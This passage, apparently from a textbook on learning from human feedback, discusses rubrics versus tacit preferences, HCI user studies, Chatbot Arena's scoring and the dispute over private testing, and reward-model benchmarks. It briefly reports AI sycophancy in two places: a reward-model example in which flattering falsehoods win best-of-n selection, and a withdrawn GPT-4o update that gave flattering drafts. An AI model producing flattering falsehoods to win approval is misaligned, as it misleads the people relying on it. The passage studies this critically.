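Adding more criteria did not close the gap. On the story task, the researchers raised the number of criteria from 8 to 144, which increased the score from 0.607 to 0.665, and they project a limit of 0.668. Better prompts and stronger judge models did not close the gap either. The researchers may still have missed some criteria, because no expert in any of the domains wrote a rubric for the study. An experienced fiction editor, for example, might supply criteria that automated searches miss.

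The text model can also score well by using cues unrelated to quality. In a set of cartoon captions, which the researchers left out of their comparisons between domains, the finalists had curly quotation marks and the other entries did not. A model could tell them apart almost perfectly (an AUC of 0.996) without judging how funny they were. On the story task, correcting for misleading cues lowers the text model's score from 0.79 toward 0.73. The 43% gap uses the uncorrected score, and at 0.73 it would be between a quarter and a third, which is still substantial.

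Spangher and colleagues define the gap as what a particular text model predicts and their criteria do not. They support the explanation that this gap is tacit knowledge only by ruling out other explanations, and they do not claim to have proved it. The labels are also imperfect. Citations measure attention as well as quality, and a project may reject good code because its priorities have changed.

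The study provides little evidence about verifiable rewards as developers use them, because 918 of its 940 program measurements are statistics of the text, such as its length or vocabulary, and only 17, all for software, run a real test. A separate, more relevant finding is that checks of mathematical correctness barely predict which answer an asker on a mathematics website accepts. Askers seem to want an explanation they can follow as well as a correct result.

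The claims about humor are the most surprising and need the most checking. The study reports that stated criteria recover a median of 85% of predictable preference across five humor tasks, and it remarks that jokes can be explained in words. One of the tasks uses moderators' decisions to remove jokes. On that task, the criteria score 0.904 in the main results but 0.701 in a robustness check, where the study describes the result as unstable. Using the lower score reduces the median only to about 81%, so the general finding still holds.

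The implications for jokes are less clear. Moderators remove posts for breaking published rules, which are already in words. The task about readers' votes excludes jokes shorter than 200 characters, which is most jokes. Its strongest single criterion is how likely a joke is to go viral, which nearly restates the outcome and doesn't necessarily explain why the joke is funny.

#### What rubrics would select

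The gap affects which texts a system would choose. When the rubric-based model and the text model chose different papers from the same group, the text model's choice was the more cited one 4.4 times as often as the rubric-based model's. The text model picked the winner more often in 13 of 16 tasks. A system trained on rubrics alone might therefore learn to produce work that meets every stated criterion and still disappoints readers. This remains a prediction, because the researchers only used the two models to rank existing and generated texts and did not train a system on rubrics.

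### Whether human comparisons are still needed

Human comparisons are hardest to justify where a program can establish correctness. Fatigue and a confident tone don't affect a proof checker's result, and more human votes would not improve it. On factual questions, a good language model may already judge better than most raters, as GPT-5.2 did in the debate experiment. AI labels are also cheap enough for developers to produce them for every new version of a policy.

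The opposing argument is that every substitute depends on human judgement somewhere. People write the principles, choose the weights in a rubric and decide which tests a program must pass. Judge models have usually learned from human preferences. The study of tacit preference adds evidence, because on most tasks a model trained on people's decisions predicted further decisions better than stated criteria did. Those decisions were citations, votes and editorial choices, so they show that human choices contain information that rubrics lack, but not that a developer has to buy comparisons from paid raters.

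Both arguments are partly right, because they apply to different qualities of an answer. A proof's validity doesn't depend on anyone's preference, though a person still has to judge whether the formal statement captures the intended theorem. But how kind a letter is depends on how people receive it, so their reactions are the only standard for a kindness score. For qualities like this, substitutes for human comparisons have to be checked against human comparisons, although checking takes far fewer of them than training does. If an AI judge agrees with people about 80% of the time, about 700 independent comparisons are enough to measure that rate to within 3 percentage points.

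High agreement between human raters and an AI judge is reassuring only when the raters are good judges. If both miss a fabricated citation, they will agree about it. Quick comparisons are therefore a weak check on difficult work, and slower judgements have to replace them. Wen and colleagues could detect misplaced approval only because several people without a time limit had already established the right answers to the questions about each passage. The developer of a coding assistant could similarly use tests to check correctness and human comparisons to judge readability, then pay a few experts to spend hours reviewing a random sample of the programs that did well on both.

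## Between machine learning and human-computer interaction

A coding assistant can do well in tests and comparisons and still slow programmers down, for instance if they spend longer checking its code than they would have spent writing their own. Detecting this requires watching people work with the assistant. Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI) routinely run such studies, while machine learning researchers more often test the model alone. The two fields have collaborated on learning from human feedback, on and off, for more than twenty years.

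### From Crayons to chatbots

In *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003), Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen described Crayons, a tool that let interface designers build image classifiers without knowing any machine learning. To make a classifier that recognised hands, a designer painted a few pixels as skin and a few as background. Crayons then trained a classifier and showed how it labelled the whole image. The designer painted corrections over the mistakes and repeated the cycle.

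Fails and Olsen described classical machine learning as working with a few carefully chosen features, little data and plenty of time for training. Crayons instead computed more than 150 features for each pixel, and designers quickly produced about 100,000 labelled pixels. The program had to pick the useful features itself, fast enough for the designer to keep correcting it. Designers added data mainly where the classifier had failed, so they chose the useful examples, as an algorithm does in active learning.

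*Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) reviews later systems of this kind. In several of the studies it covers, people behaved in ways the algorithms did not allow for. In one, a robot that constantly asked its teacher questions of its own choosing learned faster than a robot that waited for examples, but people found the questions annoying, and some lost track of what they were teaching. A robot that asked only some of the time learned just as fast, and people preferred it.

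People who train an agent with rewards also tend to give more praise than criticism. Suppose someone teaches a simulated frog to reach water, giving it an average of 0.5 points per step and ending the lesson when it arrives. A frog that gets there in 10 steps collects 5 points, and one that wanders for 100 steps collects 50. An algorithm that maximizes total reward will therefore learn to avoid the water. W. Bradley Knox, who later proposed the regret model, and Peter Stone confirmed this problem in user studies and designed an algorithm that overcomes it.

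According to Amershi and colleagues, machine learning researchers often build algorithms that tolerate noisy answers, while HCI researchers try to change the interaction so that people make fewer errors. Estimating a reliability λ for each rater is an example of the machine learning approach. Stephanie Rosenthal and Anind Dey took the HCI approach and found that people labelled data most accurately when they saw enough context and the system's own prediction, but not how uncertain the system was. It would be useful to know how often people simply copied the prediction, because copied labels add no information.

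A system can also influence the person training it. A professional cellist who was training a program to recognise her gestures discovered from its errors that her bowing was less precise than she had believed. In such cases the person and the system improve together, and testing only the algorithm does not measure the person's improvement.

Developers who use RLHF for chatbots have largely abandoned this quick cycle. Paid raters compare answers, developers train the model later, and the raters may never see the effect of their choices. The disciplines have since moved closer again. In 2025, two machine learning conferences hosted workshops that reflect this, ICML on models of human feedback and ICLR on "bidirectional" alignment, which also covers how people adapt to AI systems. The 2026 comparison of rating interfaces by Ou and colleagues combined an optimization algorithm with a user study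 of several hundred people.

### One writing assistant, two studies

Machine learning researchers usually study a model, and their evidence is its accuracy on held-out comparisons or its win rate against another model. They can easily repeat these tests for every new version, and other teams can check the results on the same data. HCI researchers study people using a system, and their evidence includes the quality of people's work, how long it takes and what they say about the system afterwards.

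Suppose a company has trained a writing assistant on comparisons between draft letters and wants to know whether the new version is better than the old one. The table shows how each discipline might test this.

| Part of the study | Machine learning | Human-computer interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Raters prefer the new version's drafts more than half the time | People write better letters with the new version |
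| Participants | Raters who did not write the requests | People with letters of their own to write |
| Design | Both versions answer the same held-out requests | Each person uses one version, chosen at random, for two weeks |
| Sample size | About 780 independent comparisons | About 350 people |
| Main measure | Win rate | Quality of the finished letters, as recipients rate it |
| Other measures | Length of drafts, factual errors | Minutes per letter, share of the draft kept, whether writers feel the letter is theirs |

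Each sample size gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, if the effect is a 55% win rate in the comparison test or a difference of 0.3 standard deviations in the user study. If each rater judges 20 pairs and choices by the same rater have a correlation of 0.1, the company needs about 2,270 comparisons from 114 raters. It can make the user study smaller by having everyone write a letter before the two weeks begin. If scores before and after correlate at 0.6, adjusting for the first letter's score reduces the number of people needed from 350 to about 224.

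A win rate doesn't measure how much work it takes to use a draft. The new version might win 60% of comparisons because its letters are warmer and more detailed. Raters read each letter once, but the writer has to check every detail and remove the ones that aren't true. If the assistant saves two minutes of drafting and adds five minutes of editing, writers are worse off, and collecting more comparisons wouldn't show this.

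The user study also has limitations. It covers a few hundred people's letters, so it will probably miss rare but serious failures that a test on 50,000 requests would catch. If the letters don't improve, the cause could be the reward model, the training or the screen layout. Amershi and colleagues warn that the effects of an interface are often hard to separate from those of the algorithm behind it. The company may also have replaced the model by the time the results arrive.

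The choice of judge matters in both studies. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book, Lambert asks whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, since a separate rater may be less open to sycophancy. But when the draft is a letter, only the writer knows whether it says what they meant.

The company could use win rates to choose one of ten new versions, then compare it with the old one in the user study. It could also ask raters to compare both versions' drafts for the participants' own requests. If writers did no better with the new version on the requests where raters strongly preferred its draft, the company would learn that its win rates are a poor measure of how well a version helps people write.

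#### Deciding on the analysis in advance

If a user study measures five independent outcomes and the new version has no effect on any of them, the probability that at least one looks significant at the 5% level is 23%. A pre-analysis plan guards against this by fixing the main outcome, the rules for excluding participants and the statistical test before anyone sees the data.

Comparison tests need such a plan just as much, because a team can try several judges, sets of prompts and versions of the model, then report only the combination with the best result. In Stanford's CS329H, the plan is due about a month before the final paper, so students get advice before the expensive work starts.

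#### Consent and privacy

A letter to a landlord might mention a divorce, though neither the landlord nor the former spouse has agreed to take part in a study. University researchers normally need approval from an ethics board and informed consent from participants, who must know what the researchers will collect, who will see it and how to withdraw. Companies that test two versions of a product on customers often rely on their terms of service instead. For the writing assistant, separate consent to the study, to later training and to public release would be better, because someone may accept one use and refuse another. The company also needs to explain that if someone withdraws, it can delete their letter but can't easily remove the letter's influence from a model it has already trained.

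Asking participants to write about invented situations protects their privacy, but they may not care much how an invented dispute with a landlord turns out. Researchers could instead leave the text on each participant's computer and collect only the time taken and the share of the draft kept, but then they couldn't check the letters for errors.

Choices can be sensitive even without the text, for example when they concern letters about an illness. In a method called randomized response, the software reports each choice correctly with probability 0.75 and reverses it otherwise, so no single record proves what a person chose. If people prefer A 75% of the time, the records will show A 62.5% of the time, and researchers can calculate the true figure from that. They then need five times as many comparisons to get the same precision as they would from unaltered choices.

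A random code for each rater lets researchers link one person's choices without storing a name, though a long record of those choices may still identify them. CS329H requires a 150-word impact statement that covers data handling and, if a project involves people, the ethical considerations. A real study needs a fuller protocol, because few of the decisions above would fit into 150 words.

### Leaderboards built on votes

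Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena, ranks language models by public vote. Anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and pick the better one or declare a tie. As in a user study, people bring their own questions. But the ranking depends only on their votes, and Arena does not measure whether the chosen answer was useful.

#### How votes become scores

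*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Arena calculates its scores. Each vote for a model counts as two wins, and a tie counts as one win for each side. Arena fits a Bradley-Terry model to these wins and converts the results to a scale like that of chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of the time, and a 10-point lead to 51.4%.

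The rule for ties can make a large difference. In the earlier example, where 40 of 100 raters see no difference between two answers, Arena's rule would put A 108 points ahead. Dropping the ties, which its organisers have also suggested, would put A 191 points ahead.

Counting every vote twice would make the ordinary standard error too small by a factor of 1.4. Arena instead uses the bootstrap, repeatedly drawing votes at random from the data and refitting the scores, then reporting how much the scores vary.

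#### Adjusting for length and style

Voters may favour long answers with headings and bullet points. Arena's style control adds these features to the model:

P(A over B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B + γz)

Here θ is a model's score, z measures how much longer or more heavily formatted A's answer is, and γ is the effect of that difference on voters. With several features, each has its own z and γ. The same method corrects for which answer a rater sees first.

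Suppose A's answer is longer in 800 of 1,000 votes and shorter in the other 200, and A wins 70% of the first group and 45% of the second. Its overall win rate is 65%. Its log-odds of winning are 0.85 when its answer is longer and −0.20 when it is shorter. The midpoint, 0.32, corresponds to a win rate of 58%, which is the estimate for answers of equal length.

If A's answers are longer because they include steps that B leaves out, adjusting for length removes part of A's real advantage, so the adjusted figure isn't necessarily fairer. Separating useful length from padding takes experiments with padded answers as well as votes.

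#### "The Leaderboard Illusion"

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million votes on 243 models and concluded that Arena's policies favoured a few large companies. Several of the co-authors work for Cohere, which enters its own models in Arena. Another co-author, Sanmi Koyejo, also co-wrote the Stanford textbook.

The best-known finding in "The Leaderboard Illusion" is that companies could test several versions of a model privately on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best score. The paper reports 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4. Arena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many versions as the site could handle.

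Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are identical. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest of 50 such scores is on average 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 14 points. Arena estimates about 11 points for 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A gain of this size can reorder closely ranked models but can't make a weak model look strong, and it shrinks as new votes come in.

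Singh and colleagues suggest much larger gains, based on a simulation. However, they give the gain as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another, and Arena objects that they chose the spread between the simulated versions arbitrarily. They also tested two identical copies of a Cohere model on the live site. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Each score has a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily explain the 17-point gap. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap between two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059 with nine models between them.

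New votes won't remove the advantage if the versions really differ, because private testing then finds the version that Arena's voters like best, and that version will keep winning. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps companies find the models people prefer. Singh and colleagues call it overfitting to the leaderboard. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) similarly argues that such rankings measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, not how well models perform in long tasks with real consequences. To settle the dispute, researchers could give one group the version that Arena's voters like best and another group the version that did best on other tests, and see which group does better work.

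The Llama 4 release showed that the model a company enters on a leaderboard can differ from the one it releases to the public. In April 2025, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model it entered was "customized" to optimize for human preference (Willison, 2025). LMArena said it would add the public version to the site separately.

The two sides also disagree about how the site's data is distributed, though their figures are similar. Singh and colleagues estimate that proprietary models received 61.4% of the data, including about 20% each for Google and OpenAI. That leaves 38.6% for open models, while Arena puts their share at 40.9%. Arena says it shows the best models more often to improve the experience for users.

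Access to this data may help a company train for the leaderboard. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a training mixture from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on the ArenaHard benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena points out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge instead of human votes. Singh and colleagues report a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the live leaderboard, but that correlation describes existing models. A model trained on Arena's prompts might gain less with live voters than on ArenaHard.

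#### What two votes can change

Huang and colleagues found that removing just 2 of the 57,477 votes in one Chatbot Arena dataset changed which model ranked first. In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a model ranked below 40th, and without them it moved from second place to first.

This is less alarming than it sounds, because the two leaders were practically tied. Suppose a model has 5,000 votes that carry an average of 0.2 units of information each. Removing two losses that each had only a 5% chance of happening would raise its score by about a third of a point, far less than its standard error of more than 5 points. Removing 17 of 109,892 games, chosen by the same method, changed the top team in a basketball dataset, so this sensitivity is not specific to language models.

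More troublingly, in some datasets a model lost its place as sole leader when Huang and colleagues removed a small fraction of the votes, even under the stricter ranking that takes confidence intervals into account. Bootstrap intervals reflect how much a score varies when the votes are redrawn at random, so they don't protect against a result that depends on a few unusual votes.

The leader on MT-bench, an older benchmark, was much more secure. Changing the leader took 92 of 3,355 human judgements. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because MT-bench used expert raters and 80 carefully designed questions. MT-bench also has only six models, which may have been further apart in quality.

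AI judges did not make the rankings consistently more stable. Removing 9 of 49,938 AI judgements changed the leader on Chatbot Arena, and removing 40 of 2,400 changed it on MT-bench. Both AI judges and public votes can also be manipulated. Huang and colleagues cite work in which a few hundred planted votes among 1.7 million significantly changed the top of the ranking.

#### Current practice

LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) limits the ranking to generally available models, and since September 2025 the site has kept a public log of changes to its methods. It releases only a fraction of its data. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, LMArena also promised to mark retired models. It promised in the same reply that if more than 10 models were tested privately in parallel, it would label a score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes arrived.

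Arena now sells a testing service to companies as well as ranking models. Lambert's *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* reports that Arena's annualized revenue reached about $100 million in 2026, within about eight months of the service's launch. This gives Arena a reason to keep its customers happy, but it is not evidence that their money affects the ranking. Anyone choosing a model should treat a lead of a few points as a tie and try the leading candidates on their own tasks.

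### Do reward-model benchmarks predict results?

Developers use benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 to choose a reward model before they spend money on training. Lambert calls accuracy on such benchmarks "a proxy for a proxy" because it stands in for the quality of the trained policy, which itself stands in for what people want.

A reward model can score well on such a test and still be dangerous to optimize. Suppose that 5% of a policy's answers contain a flattering falsehood, and a reward model always ranks these answers first but orders all others correctly. In 9.5% of random pairs, exactly one answer has this flaw, so the reward model is right in about 90% of comparisons. But if the system generates 16 answers to each prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one, it will pick a flattering falsehood for 56% of prompts. Another reward model could have the same 90% accuracy but make all its mistakes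 on near-ties, where they do little harm.

The experimental evidence is mixed. RewardBench 2, which Lambert co-wrote, found that its scores predicted the results of best-of-n sampling well but were a weaker guide to training with PPO. Across the seven rules for choosing pairs in the earlier table, from the comparison by Melikidze and colleagues, the rank correlation between reward-model accuracy and performance after DPO is about zero. It rises to about 0.6 without the rule that always paired the same two Qwen models. DPO doesn't use the reward model, so these correlations are evidence about the datasets more than about the benchmark.

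Part of the problem is that a benchmark made from other models' answers may miss the errors that a particular policy will exploit. According to Lambert, comparisons are most useful for training when the answers come from the current model or a closely related one, because models differ in how they write. A developer can test for such errors cheaply by generating 16 answers to each of several hundred prompts, keeping the highest-scoring answer to each, and asking careful raters to compare it with a random answer from the same set.

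### What people choose and what they endorse

A leaderboard or a reward model can predict people's choices accurately and still mislead a developer about what is good for those people. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, models this problem by giving each person two ways of deciding, one impulsive and one reflective. Someone may eat a whole bowl of crisps on impulse and wish the host had not put it on the table. People may keep scrolling because they value what they see or because they find it hard to stop, and the length of their visit doesn't show which.

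For example, suppose that after each post on a social media site, a user continues with probability 0.8. An average visit then lasts 5 posts. If each post is worth 0.5 more to the user, on reflection, than the time it takes, the visit has a net value of 2.5. A new ranking raises the probability of continuing to 0.9 but chooses posts that are worth 0.1 less than the time they take. The average visit doubles to 10 posts, so a company that measured engagement would consider the new ranking much better, even though the visit's net value falls to −1.

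More data on scrolling would not correct the error, because the data already record accurately what people do, but a different kind of observation might. If users decide on reflection whether to open the site, those who regret long visits may come less often or delete the app. Return visits after a month would then be a better measure of value than minutes per visit, though habit can also affect whether people return.

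Smitha Milli and others tested the difference between engagement and stated preference on Twitter in 2023. About 800 users judged posts selected for them by the site's engagement-based ranking and posts from a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. Roughly six in ten of the political posts selected by the ranking expressed anger, compared with about half in the chronological feed. The political posts selected by the ranking were also more hostile to the other political side and made readers feel worse about it. Users did not prefer these posts.

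The researchers then reordered the posts by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced angry, partisan and hostile content, but it may also have reinforced echo chambers. Stated preferences are therefore not neutral either. People may give the answer that sounds responsible, and someone who asks for fewer hostile posts may also be asking to see no opposing views. The study measured reactions to individual posts, so it doesn't show how people would feel after months with either ranking.

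The same gap can arise with a writing assistant. A user who has just received a flattering draft of a letter may click thumbs-up at once, as users of the withdrawn GPT-4o update may have done. If the company asked a week later whether they were glad they had sent the letter, they would have had time to see how the recipient responded. These answers arrive slowly and many people won't reply, so a company could not train on them alone, but it could use a few thousand to find out which immediate reactions predict later approval.

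### Who can study the data

Most of this research needs preference data and a record of how people produced it, and few outsiders have both. In his chapter on preference data, Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has fully open human preference data released with the methods used to collect it. In his lecture, he more cautiously says "very few" do. In both, he names Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets as the main recent examples of open data. Many open datasets of human choices exist, such as PRISM, but they are not the complete record behind a released model.

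Cost is one reason. Lambert estimates that a small contract with a data supplier costs about $500,000 over six weeks, and the buyer can expect to discard a larger share of the early batches than of later ones. Suppliers favour large or well-known customers, and their standard contracts often forbid buyers from releasing the results. University groups therefore tend to study older public datasets or use AI feedback, neither of which can show how today's professional raters work.

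Even a company that pays for data may know little about how its interface affects the answers it collects. Lambert calls interface design for data collection more of an art than a science. For example, he says users may think a reasoning model is less intelligent if it replies too quickly, even though they want faster answers. An HCI researcher could test this by showing the same answer after different delays, but would need access to the company's interface and its permission to publish the results.

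The instructions given to raters are equally hard to obtain. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT in 2022 and later removed them, and Lambert keeps a copy on his website. Companies also publish descriptions of how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Outside researchers can check whether a finished model follows such a description. When it doesn't, they can't tell whether the instructions, the raters' choices or the training caused the failure without seeing the instructions and the comparisons.
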